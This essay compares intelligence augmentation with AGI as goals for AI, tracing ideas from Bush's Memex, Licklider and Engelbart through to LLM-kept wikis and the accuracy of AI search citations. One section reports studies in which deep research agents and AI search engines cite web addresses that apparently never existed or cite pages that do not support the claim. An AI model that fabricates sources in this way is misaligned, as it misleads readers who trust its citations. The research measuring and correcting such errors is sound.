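# Intelligence Augmentation: Making People More Capable as an Alternative Goal to AGI

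## Extending human thought or replacing it

Intelligence augmentation (IA) means helping people understand and solve more by improving the tools, notations, methods and training they use to think. The term also refers to the view that people should judge computers, including AI, by how much they extend what humans can discover, understand and decide. This view is older than the field of AI. In 1945 the American engineer Vannevar Bush described the Memex, an imaginary desk for storing and linking a personal library, and in the early 1960s the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart drew up research programmes based on similar ideas.

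The main rival aim to intelligence augmentation is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, without human help. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Many people want both, but the two aims lead researchers to build different things and to judge success differently.

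### The Dartmouth programme and its rival

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) gave the field of AI its name in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which requested a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody could yet write programs that took full advantage of existing computers. The seven topics they listed, from neural networks to randomness in creative thinking, all concern the machine by itself rather than a person working with it.

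*Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a vision that treats human intelligence as something to replicate and eventually replace. The idea of replacement is the paper's own interpretation. McCarthy and colleagues proposed to simulate intelligence, which a scientist can want to do without wanting a machine to take anyone's job. Replacement became explicit later, when companies began to define AGI by the work it would take over.

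*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) aimed to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. The person might understand faster, understand better, or reach a useful understanding of a situation that had been too complex for them before. They might also find solutions faster, find better ones, or find one where they had previously found none. Engelbart wanted to improve the trained person together with their tools, language and methods. A brilliant machine that leaves its user no more capable than before fails by this standard, though it succeeds by that of the Dartmouth proposal.

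Engelbart's definition is broad, and so are most later ones. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, use the example of a calculator, which gets a person to the right answer without improving their arithmetic. On the usual view, it is therefore only a tool and doesn't enhance the person. They propose "intellectual augmentation" as a wider category that includes improvements to decisions and mental performance even when the person's own functioning stays the same. Under this category, handing a problem to a machine and taking back the answer can also count as augmentation, and much of the later argument is about whether it should.

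A neighbouring field, usually called "augmented humans" research, mostly concerns the body. In *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research*, Villa and El Ali (2026) analysed papers from the field's main conference series and found that the leading themes were touch interfaces, wearable sensors, eye tracking, embodied interaction and sport.

### AGI, automation, tools and agents

Researchers do not agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR quotes a 1997 definition from international security research, under which AGI would be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive abilities that well-educated people commonly have, without reference to the economy, and says its definition does not directly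 predict automation.

The economic version usefully ties an abstract debate to something people care about. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes it for mixing a claim about capability with the economics of deployment. The same system could count as AGI or not, depending on what it costs to run. "Autonomous" is the word in OpenAI's definition that matters most to the dispute with augmentation. Advocates of augmentation can accept a machine that has broad, human-level understanding and helps people use that understanding, but they object to making independence from people the goal.

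Automation means having a machine do a task in place of a person. It is a much narrower idea than AGI because it applies to one task at a time, and it can be compatible with augmentation. Software that plots a graph automates the plotting and augments the scientist who reads the graph. Whether a product automates or augments depends partly on how much of the work one considers.

Two more terms describe what a system is permitted to do. Tool AI returns information or plans and leaves every action to a person. Agent AI pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions itself. Usage is messy here. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent": OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, stresses that a language model directs its own process and its own use of tools. (Engineers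 also use "tool" for a function that an agent can call, such as a web search. That is a different sense of the word.)

Whether an AI system is a tool or an agent doesn't determine whether it augments people or automates their work. A translation program is a tool that only returns text, but it does the translator's job. An agent that spends the night fetching and cleaning records for a historian takes thousands of actions by itself, and its work may help the historian understand the period better. Whether AI that only advises is safer than AI that acts is a separate dispute.

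### One literature review under two aims

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes several ways a user and an AI agent could investigate how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, its software tools and the computer it works on stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

When the user is the operator, they plan the work and do most of the reading. The AI suggests queries when they open a search engine, summarises a report when they click a button, looks up literature on a concept they highlight, and completes lines of code while they chart a dataset. The user decides which reports matter and which data to trust. Feng and colleagues think this arrangement suits high-stakes work and people who are building a skill.

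When the user is a collaborator, the AI drafts a plan and the person edits it. In the example of a research review, the person has the AI read and summarise reports but handles the hypotheses and data analysis themselves. The person can take over if the AI stops making progress or cites references that do not exist. A user who is a consultant gives up the ability to take over. The AI plans and carries out the review for longer periods, asking which areas to explore, and the person can comment, pause it or request changes.

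Full automation goes further. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) describes generative AI working as an autonomous agent, with the person supplying a goal and some criteria for success. The AI plans, searches, reads and writes, and the person receives a finished review.

Somebody who needs a paragraph of background by noon is plainly better off with the finished review, but a doctoral student about to spend three years on the subject may be worse off with it, because the reading was how they were going to learn which studies are weak and which questions nobody has asked. Two reviews could be word for word the same and still leave their readers able to do different things next.

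### Why one model can serve both aims

Erler and Müller distinguish AI as a research programme to create goal-reaching agents from AI as a set of methods such as machine learning and search. Somebody can reject the programme as a goal and still use every one of the methods. Developers can likewise use a particular model without making it an autonomous agent. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treat it as a choice that developers make separately from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run unsupervised all day if the job is simple enough.

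Some evidence suggests that how people use a model affects the result. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which Chen and Chan compared two ways of using language models in creative work. As a "sounding board" that commented on people's own drafts, the model helped non-experts get closer to expert quality. As a "ghostwriter" that produced the main text, it hurt the experts, who anchored on what it had written.

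Developers choose what to train a model for as well as how to design it. In *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, AI players trained for cooperation score far higher with human partners than AI players trained only with copies of themselves. Kulveit and colleagues cite that result alongside work by Bansal and others, who showed that making a model more accurate on its own can make the human–AI team perform worse, because people find a very complex model hard to predict. So one model can serve both aims, but not necessarily equally well, and the model that performs best alone may not be the best partner.

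Most benchmarks test AI with no human present. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Kulveit and colleagues add that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, so a model gets little credit for stopping to ask a good clarifying question. Developers have every commercial reason to build for what leaderboards measure, and if they do, they will give the habits of a good partner the lowest priority.

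### Three claims that people run together

Advocates of augmentation may be claiming that it describes how people use AI, that it is the standard for judging AI, or that it should replace AGI as the field's goal. Evidence for one of these claims is often presented as evidence for another.

The descriptive claim can be checked by counting tasks. Kulveit and colleagues cite a figure from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, in which an automatic classifier labelled 52% of tasks as augmenting the human, up from 47% in 2025. This measures how people and the model divided the work, not whether anyone became more capable. A fall to 10% next year would not by itself show whether the change was good.

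Treating augmentation as a standard is a claim about values and measurement. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to ask how much more a person or team can achieve with the AI, rather than whether the AI can replace a person on the task. They would keep benchmarks that test the AI alone as a cheap first screen and save full trials with real participants for systems close to deployment. Someone could accept all this and still want to build AGI, perhaps because they think the most general machine would also make the best assistant. The Bansal result is a reason to doubt that this follows automatically, but it does not show that it is false.

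The claim about goals is the most ambitious and needs the most support. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) come close to making it in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They argue that the term gives a false impression of consensus and lets incentives determine the field's goals. One of their examples is a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. They concede that some attempts to define AGI better do help, but they think a single unifying vision is part of the problem, and that the term now carries too much hype for careful definition to fix the problem.

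They want many specific goals instead, and offer "supporting and benefiting human beings" only if the field insists on a single one. That goal is broader than augmentation, since a fully automated cancer screening service would benefit people without extending anybody's thinking. Their argument also counts against promoting augmentation as the one goal for everybody. Showing that AGI is a poor target is not enough to justify putting augmentation in its place.

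### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and models have solved famous open problems in mathematics. The case for augmentation can therefore no longer rest on what machines cannot do.

The case for augmentation has often rested on what machines cannot do. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, still lists among AI's limitations that it will not handle many complex or unfamiliar situations alone in the foreseeable future, so people must stay involved. That may remain true in some jobs for a long time, but it is a poor basis for a goal because each new model can make it less true. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, already conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most of its functions one day, and defended partnership for the years in between, which he said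 might number 10 or 500.

Advocates make four main arguments that do not assume the machine is incapable. The practical argument is that people and AI together can reach results that neither reaches alone, and Engelbart added that the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output. The economic argument, which Kulveit and colleagues take from labour economics, is that technology that complements workers tends to raise productivity and can raise wages, while technology that substitutes for them can push wages down and widen inequality. The humanistic argument, from Elmqvist and colleagues, is that dignity and democracy require giving people who use AI or live with its consequences a say in how it is built and deployed. The safety argument, stated most starkly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), is that risk rises as users cede more control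 to the system.

Of these four arguments, the practical one weakens most as AI improves, because a human partner has little to add to a machine that does better alone. The safety argument gets stronger, since a more capable agent can do more damage when nobody is checking its work.

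## The Memex and the tools that followed it

Vannevar Bush thought that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could use. In *As We May Think* (1945), he gave the example of Gregor Mendel's laws of genetics, which the world lost for a generation because Mendel's paper did not reach the few people who could have understood and extended it. Bush had no doubt that the same thing was still happening.

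Bush blamed library filing systems for making research hard to find, and he didn't want scientists to publish less. A librarian files each item in one place, under a letter or a number, and the reader has to trace it from class to subclass, then go back and start again for the next one. People instead remember by association, with one thought calling up another, and Bush wanted a machine that let readers move between documents the same way.

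### How the Memex would have worked

Bush never built the Memex, which he described as a desk with a microfilm library in one end. The owner buys most of the contents on film, including books, newspapers and periodicals. To add a letter or a page of notes, they lay it on a transparent plate on top of the desk and press a lever to photograph it onto the next blank stretch of film. To read a book, they tap its code on a keyboard, checking a code book if necessary, and the title page appears on one of several slanted screens. Another lever turns the pages one at a time, or by ten or a hundred if they push it further.

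Bush admitted that all of this was conventional. The new part was the associative trail, a named and lasting sequence of links between items. To start one, the owner makes up a name, enters it in the code book and types it on the keyboard. Two items appear side by side on the screens, each with some blank code spaces at the bottom. When the owner presses a single key, the desk joins the items by printing the trail's name in a code space on each, along with a pattern of dots that a photocell can read as the index number of the other item. Afterwards, when either item is on a screen, the owner can press a button to bring up the other. An item can belong to any number of trails, and the owner can run through a whole trail with a lever like the one that turns pages.

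Bush imagined a Memex owner who wants to know why the short Turkish bow apparently did better than the English longbow in the Crusades. The owner finds a sketchy encyclopedia article, then a passage in a history, links the two, and keeps adding items and comments to the trail. When it becomes clear that the elasticity of the materials mattered a lot, the owner starts a side trail through physics textbooks and tables of constants, and inserts a page of their own analysis. Several years later, a friend is talking about how people resist useful inventions. The owner remembers that the Europeans never adopted the Turkish bow, calls up the trail, and photographs all of it for the friend, who links the copy into a trail in their own Memex.

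Bush claimed that someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill the desk. He also expected a million volumes to fit into one end of a desk. At 300 pages a volume, that is 300 million pages, which would take 60,000 days, or about 164 years, to enter. His claim is therefore a little generous but roughly right, if microfilm could shrink a page 100 times in each direction, as he assumed. The microfilm he had shrank a page only 20 times in each direction, so the same desk would have held one twenty-fifth as much and filled up in under seven years.

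The Memex would have been better for returning to documents than for discovering them, because a trail exists only if somebody has looked at two items and seen a connection. A biologist with a Memex in 1880 could have had Mendel's paper on film in the desk and never come across it, because nobody had linked it to anything. Bush's answer was a new profession of "trail blazers", who would make useful trails through the common record, and encyclopedias with trails already in them. These would have led the biologist to Mendel's paper only if a trail blazer had noticed it.

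### Repetitive thought and mature thought

Bush expected machines to take over a good deal of thinking. He counted as repetitive any thought that follows set rules, including adding, solving equations and even formal logic. He imagined a device that would take a set of premises and produce conclusion after conclusion as somebody turned a crank. Once a person has chosen the data and the procedure, he argued, a machine can do the rest, but he did not think it could do the choosing. "For mature thought there is no mechanical substitute," he wrote, and he described a mathematician as, above all, somebody with intuitive judgment about which manipulations to use.

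AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which contradicts Bush's division of work between mathematician and machine. Software that checks a finished proof line by line is roughly his logic machine. Finding a proof is much harder, because the rules permit far more moves at each step than any machine could try. Whatever finds the proof has to choose well among those moves, and Bush thought only the mathematician could supply that judgment. People perhaps still decide which problems are worth solving and what a result means, but that is a smaller role than the one Bush gave them.

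The Memex doesn't depend on the division. The desk would be useful to a person who wants to keep track of years of their own reading, whether or not machines can prove theorems.

### Goldberg's machine, and trails that go stale

Buckland (1992), in *Emanuel Goldberg, electronic document retrieval, and Vannevar Bush's Memex*, places the Memex in the context of the 1930s, when microfilm was the exciting technology. People usually treat it as a forecast of the computer age, but Bush wrote the essay in 1939, six years before he published it. By 1927, Emanuel Goldberg, head of the camera company Zeiss Ikon in Dresden, had designed a machine that searched microfilm automatically, and he had two prototypes by 1931.

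Each document on Goldberg's film carried a code of opaque marks. The operator inserted a card with holes in the pattern they wanted and ran the film between a lamp and a photocell. When a document's marks covered every hole in the card, they briefly blocked the light to the photocell, which signaled a match. In 1933 Nazis assaulted Goldberg, who was of Jewish origin, and he lost his professorship and left for Paris. His machine almost entirely disappeared from the literature.

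Bush's own team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a faster microfilm selector between 1938 and 1940. Buckland doubts that Bush knew the details of Goldberg's selector, partly because Bush's design was clumsier and used a bank of photocells where Goldberg's needed only one. Bernstein (2006), in *Emanuel Goldberg*, notes that documents Bush received in 1938 did refer to Goldberg's work, though he may not have read them or understood their significance. The Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet had also thought about links, and in 1934 he described a set of machines that would store each piece of information along with its relationships to the others. Bush's version stands out because private readers make the links for their own purposes.

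Buckland thinks this was a mistake. He argues that a trail is just an index term, and a bad one, because it records what one person considered relevant at one moment. Other people will judge relevance differently, and the owner's judgment will change as they learn more. He concludes that a set of trails would stay appropriate only if its user learned nothing new.

Buckland's criticism goes too far. The owner of the bow trail came back to it years later for a different purpose, and it was still useful because it kept the order of the argument and the owner's comments, which an index term does not. But Buckland is right about the upkeep. Bush gave the memex no way to revise its own links, so anyone with thousands of trails would have had to update them by hand.

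### Hypertext, the Web and personal notes

Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s for text with links that a reader can follow. In the same decade, Engelbart, who also drew on Bush's essay, was building linked documents into a working system. Nelson spent decades on a system called Xanadu, in which authors and readers would make links visible from both ends, and quotations would stay connected to their originals. Authors could therefore find out who was citing them. But keeping both ends of every link in step requires a single system that tracks everyone's documents, and Xanadu never came into general use.

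The Web, which Tim Berners-Lee proposed in 1989, dropped that requirement. Anyone writing a page can link to another page without asking permission. The link runs one way. Every reader of the first page can see it, but the owner of the second page isn't told about it, and the link breaks if they move or delete that page. This made the Web very easy to join, and it is also why so many old links are dead. *The Seven Ages of Information Retrieval*, a history from the Web's early years, remarked that linking by hand was coming back just as the field seemed to be settling on statistical methods.

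The Web still falls short of the Memex because most readers follow other people's links and can't add their own. Bawden, an information scientist, reports the view that Bush was really foreseeing personal information management. Search engines helped with Mendel's problem because they can find a page the searcher has never heard of by matching the words on it.

Personal note programs such as Roam and Obsidian are closer to what Bush described. The user links two notes by typing the name of one inside the other, and the program shows the link in both notes. The user makes every link and can inspect them all, but the weak point is again the tedious upkeep. Gwern complained in *Nenex* that such programs used language models only for small improvements like suggesting links or edits, because their designers had settled on the basic structure long before the models existed.

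### Notes that a language model keeps

In April 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy proposed giving the upkeep to a large language model (LLM). *Memory as Metabolism* (Miteski, 2026) describes the three layers of his "LLM wiki". The raw sources are documents that the model reads but never changes. The wiki is a set of linked text files that the model writes and revises as new sources arrive. The schema is a page of instructions for organising the wiki, which the user and the model work out together. The user then queries the wiki rather than the original documents.

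Karpathy compared his idea to the Memex. *LN*, pumacp's page of notes on the proposal, argues that the model supplies the one thing Bush lacked, a way of maintaining the trails. This answers Buckland fairly directly, since a model can rework the links whenever the user learns something.

Early reports are encouraging, but the tools are still rough. A journalist at Platformer called the wiki easily the most useful thing they had tried that year for the desk part of the job, but compared maintaining it to maintaining a vintage sports car. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026), which itself proposes a more capable version, examined the code of several open-source versions and rated them as prototypes for personal use. The blogger aksel went through the comments on Karpathy's proposal and picked out two practical limits: at around 100 to 200 pages the index becomes too long for the model to read at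 once, and there is no rule for deciding which source to accept when two disagree.

Some systems leave the linking entirely to a language model, with no person involved. A-MEM, from 2025, is a memory for AI agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a web of short notes, each with a description, keywords, tags and links. A new note can also cause the model to rewrite the descriptions of old ones. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) explains that the model compares the new note with candidate notes from the store and selects which ones to connect.

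Other developers have tried to keep the results readable. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes SOMEM, in which the agent chooses the topics of its documents and how to arrange them, but the system adds to the source records without ever editing or deleting them. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a wiki of plain text files that the user can open and edit without the agent.

Readable files help only if somebody reads them, and a person with 2,000 notes that a model relinks every night is not going to check the changes each morning. Miteski worries that such a wiki will slowly entrench its user's mistakes, because it keeps what the user returns to and finds useful. He proposes holding new material in a buffer and judging it in batches, so that several entries that contradict an established view can count together. He also proposes suspending the best-connected entries from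 time to time to see whether the answers get worse without them. He has not tested these measures, and he concedes that they would not stop a wiki from reinforcing its user's false beliefs.

Developers also disagree about what to do with a claim that has gone out of date. *Beyond Memory* (2026) presents a design that leaves such claims in place, in contrast to a version of the LLM wiki that overwrites them. Leaving them seems better for Bush's purposes. The bow trail was worth reopening because it recorded how its owner had reached a conclusion, including the owner's page of analysis. A model that condensed the trail into a current summary would have removed much of its value. People may also learn less when a model finds the connections for them.

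### How often AI search citations hold up

An AI search engine makes its links when someone asks a question, by retrieving pages, writing an answer and attaching citations. This could do more than any Memex trail to help people find neglected work like Mendel's, since the model can match a paper to a question that nobody had connected with it. Readers can inspect the citations, and researchers have begun checking them in bulk.

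Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, reach more than two billion people. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 claims and automatically checked the claims against the cited pages. About 11% of the claims lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about the rest of the 11%.

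The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. An unsupported claim may still be true. But readers can catch a contradiction only by opening the source, and Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users more satisfied.

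It is unclear whether the Overviews cite better sources than an ordinary search returns. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in the Overviews are more credible on average than the full first page of results, but slightly less credible than the top three links, which people are most likely to open. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that generative search engines are less likely than traditional ones to retrieve pages from educational and government institutions.

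"Deep research" agents run many searches and write long reports, but some of the pages they cite don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten models and agents gave as sources. Depending on the model, between 3% and 13% of the addresses failed and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. The model had probably made these up, though the archive is incomplete and a few may have been real. Other addresses led to pages that had existed but since disappeared. The two deep research agents made up addresses about twice as often as the ordinary search models, but Google's agent accounts for that gap, since OpenAI's made up only 3.5% of its addresses.

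Those models are now old. Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small tool that tests whether a web address works, and let them correct their own citations. The rate of confirmed failures fell from 5–16% to under 1%.

A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) measured this in AI-Q, a deep research system. Its citation recall, roughly the share of statements that their citations support, was 64.5%, and better instructions about citing raised it only to 69.6%. People have made similar complaints since AI search began. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) compared eight AI search engines and judged them all bad at citing news.

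### What people lose when they get an answer instead of a list

Perfect citations would not satisfy Shah and Bender (2022), who argue in *Situating Search* that people search to learn a subject, compare options and work out what they should have asked, as well as to look up facts. Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that it is "infantilizing" to suppose that we get information by having an expert hand it to us.

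One of their examples is a person who is about to lose their home and asks who can help. A list of results might include government offices, religious and secular charities, and companies that prey on people in this position. Looking through it gives the person some idea of what is available and some practice in telling the good from the bad. A single written answer hides that range. In another example, someone in the United States asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, not knowing that the right number depends on their hospital or insurer. A list names the organisation beside each number, so the person has a chance to notice the problem.

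Shah and Bender add that a direct answer sounds final and can make a bad question seem legitimate. In 2021, for example, Google answered a query about the ugliest language in India with Kannada, which some 40 million people speak. Shah and Bender accept that a dialogue agent can help people who know exactly what they are looking for. For other searches, they want tools that support browsing and comparison and display sources prominently.

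Part of this is now out of date. Shah and Bender were criticising proposals from Google researchers and executives for systems built around a language model, and they saw nothing in the design that reliably tied a citation to the text. Most of the claims in the Overviews do come from the pages they cite, and half of the Overviews cite eight pages or more. Shah and Bender also thought a dialogue agent would need science-fiction advances to stand in for a human specialist on the nurse question, but current models can easily ask who your insurer is.

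The two kinds of search may complement each other. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) found that ranked lists can show more perspectives and change less over time, while generative search can combine material from a wider range of sources. *Generative AI's aggregated knowledge versus web-based curated knowledge* (2024) suggests that chat may encourage people to pause and evaluate, whereas clickbait in search results hurries them into decisions.

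The eviction example is harder to answer. If asked, a model can list organisations and say who runs each one and which to avoid. But Shah and Bender are worried about people who don't know what to ask for. Developers could train a model to check what the person needs before answering and to lay out the options unprompted, though this would do little for its benchmark scores.

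## Person and machine as one system

The Memex would have helped its owner find and connect documents, but the owner would still have had to do the thinking. Between 1956 and 1962, three researchers tried to explain how a machine could strengthen thinking as well. Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) proposed a machine that would do most of the searching for an answer. Licklider wanted a computer to take over the routine work that thinking requires. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) proposed redesigning the whole way a person works, with the computer as one component.

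### Intelligence as selection

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He compared intellectual problems to the engineering problems of ancient Rome. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves, but the real advance came when engineers learned to use the power of steam. By the 1950s a workman had about a thousand horsepower available, some ten thousand times what his own muscles could supply. An intelligence amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would let somebody bring an IQ of a million to a problem. (IQ ranks people against each other, so the figure means little except as a measure of his ambition.)

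Ashby thought that ideas were easy to produce. A child who doodles symbols for long enough will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1, along with a great many false equations. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in one cubic centimetre of air represent that equation, in a suitable code, more than 100,000 times a second. The mathematician differs from the child and the air by rejecting the false versions. Ashby therefore treated intelligence as the power of appropriate selection, and he argued that a machine could amplify selection.

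Information theory offers a way to measure how much the person and the machine each contribute to a choice. Choosing one of N equally likely options takes log₂N bits, so a choice between two takes one bit. Suppose an architect has to make 20 yes-or-no decisions about a building. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible designs, and choosing one of them takes 20 bits. If a program discards all but eight designs and the architect picks one of them, the architect supplies log₂8 = 3 bits and the program supplies the other 17.

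Ashby gives the example of a man who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them, a one-bit choice. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit choice. The man's small selection sets off a much larger one, just as a stoker's shovelling sets off the burning of the coal.

Bits measure how many alternatives somebody has ruled out, not how difficult or important the choice was. The architect's three bits may settle whether anyone will want to live in the building. But if the program has already discarded the best design, the architect can't recover it by choosing well among the remaining eight. When an assistant returns a single answer, the person can only accept or reject it, which is one bit at most. Somebody who accepts 19 answers out of 20 supplies about 0.29 bits per answer, and most of their influence comes from what they asked for.

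Ashby also had to explain how a machine could select an answer that its designer did not know. His method was to connect the system that needs fixing to a second system, which sends random changes into the first and stops only when the first meets the designer's conditions. He had built a small machine of this kind, the Homeostat, in which four boxes of components acted on one another and moved four needles. Whenever the needles were not stable at the centre, the machine tried new settings from about 300,000 random combinations. Nobody had worked out in advance which combinations would succeed.

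Blind search of this kind is hopeless for large problems. With a thousand components and a hundred possible settings for each, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. But if the machine can test each component separately, it needs to try only 100,000 settings, which would take a little over a day at one per second. In the architect example, separate testing would reduce the search from 1,048,576 combinations to 40 options. Decisions about a real building affect one another, though. For example, a larger window changes how much heating the building needs. Ashby hoped that social and economic problems would often break into separate parts, but he admitted the question needed more work.

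In one of his examples, the person asks for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. The machine finds a way of organising society that meets these conditions. The person may not understand economics any better afterwards, and a police state might meet the conditions. Despite its name, the intelligence amplifier is a machine that solves problems by itself once someone has said what they want.

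### How Licklider spent his working day

Licklider worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he studied how the ear and brain process sound. According to Rheingold (1985), a history of the people who developed interactive computing, his model of how people perceive pitch had become too complicated to work out by hand. He wanted to know how scientists spent their time but could not find a study that measured it, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours.

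Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours teaching an assistant to plot them, then saw the relationships at once when the graphs were finished. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

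Licklider based the 85 per cent figure only on himself. He decided which hours counted as thinking, and he gave up on the detailed log he had planned because keeping it was taking over the day. He said he hoped he was not typical but feared he was. The figure is best read as an anecdote. He was also embarrassed to notice that he had been choosing research problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable. If other scientists did the same, the drudgery not only took up their time but also kept them from attempting some questions.

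Computers of the period were little help with this. The user encoded a problem on punched cards, handed them to a specialist and collected a printout hours or days later. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle that way. The commander would formulate the problem today, see a programmer tomorrow and receive a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week. Even when there was no hurry, the user had to know exactly what to ask before starting. Licklider wanted a computer that could help while a person was still working out the question, by exposing flaws in the reasoning and turning up unexpected results.

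Licklider proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very unlikely situations that no program covered, and vaguely remember relevant work, such as a paper published just after World War II. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and look things up. It could also do some pattern matching and diagnosis, but in a clearly secondary role.

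Licklider did not regard every combination of person and machine as a partnership. In some large control systems, engineers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, and the operators did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He suggested calling these "humanly extended machines." A worker who spends the day approving an AI system's output because the company doesn't quite trust it yet would probably fit this category.

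### What faster preparation could gain

A short calculation shows how much a computer could save somebody who worked as Licklider did. Let a job take 1 unit of time, with 0.85 for preparation and 0.15 for thinking. If the computer makes preparation s times faster and the thinking takes as long as before, the total time is

T = 0.15 + 0.85/s

When preparation becomes 10 times faster, the total time falls to 0.15 + 0.085 = 0.235, so the person finishes the task about 4.3 times faster. Making preparation 100 times faster gives a speed-up of about 6.3. Even instant preparation would leave the 0.15 spent thinking, which limits the speed-up to 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program finishes when only part of it is sped up.

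The calculation is an illustration, and Licklider did not make it himself. It assumes that his 85 per cent applies to other people, that preparation and thinking are separate, and that using the computer adds no work. If explaining the task and checking the results took a tenth of the original time, the total would rise to 0.335 of it and the speed-up would fall from 4.3 to about 3. The person might also learn less by skipping the preparation, since someone who spends hours making six experiments comparable learns a good deal about how each one went wrong.

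In another respect the calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the person keeps doing the same jobs. With preparation ten times faster, a scientist could take on problems that Licklider had avoided as too laborious, and T does not include the value of that work. Thinking would also take up about 64 per cent of working time (0.15 of every 0.235 units) instead of 15 per cent, which not everyone could sustain for a full day.

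### An interim of 10 or 500 years

Licklider conceded that machines would eventually dominate thinking, partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. He based his guess at how long that would take on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. He reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 to use it, though the 15 might be "10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in human history.

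The interim has lasted much longer than 15 years. Karpathy (2023) judged in *Licklider 1960* that Licklider's division of labour, in which the computer does the busywork and the person does the thinking, had prevailed for 64 years. He thought computers had begun to do some general thinking only in the previous year or so. AI models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and the interim may be nearly over, at least in that field.

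Licklider also thought that language might be the most serious obstacle to symbiosis. He observed that people give each other goals but have to give a computer every step. A driver leaving Boston for Los Angeles, for example, does not start with a detailed route. Karpathy notes that most programming still consisted of step-by-step instructions six decades later. Language models have largely removed this obstacle, since anyone can now state a goal in plain English. But this also lets people hand over the whole job, including the hypotheses and evaluation that Licklider had reserved for them.

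If a machine also does the thinking ten times faster, the whole job goes ten times faster rather than 4.3 times, and replacing the person becomes more efficient than working with them. Licklider had shown that people waste time on drudgery, but he had not argued that they should keep the rest of the work when a machine can do it better. He said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An argument for keeping the partnership beyond that interim period therefore needs a reason other than efficiency.

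### Engelbart's trained person

Engelbart, who worked at Stanford Research Institute, wrote his 1962 report for the US Air Force. He began by observing that nobody tackles a complex problem with an unaided brain. People rely on physical tools, which he called artifacts, and on language, by which he meant the concepts they divide the world into and the symbols they attach to those concepts. They also have methods for organising their work, and training in how to use all of these. Engelbart called the person and these aids together the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he or she is Trained.

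Language can make a person more capable without changing their brain. For example, numbers let a shepherd check a flock of 27 sheep by remembering "27" and counting, instead of remembering what each animal looks like and checking for every one.

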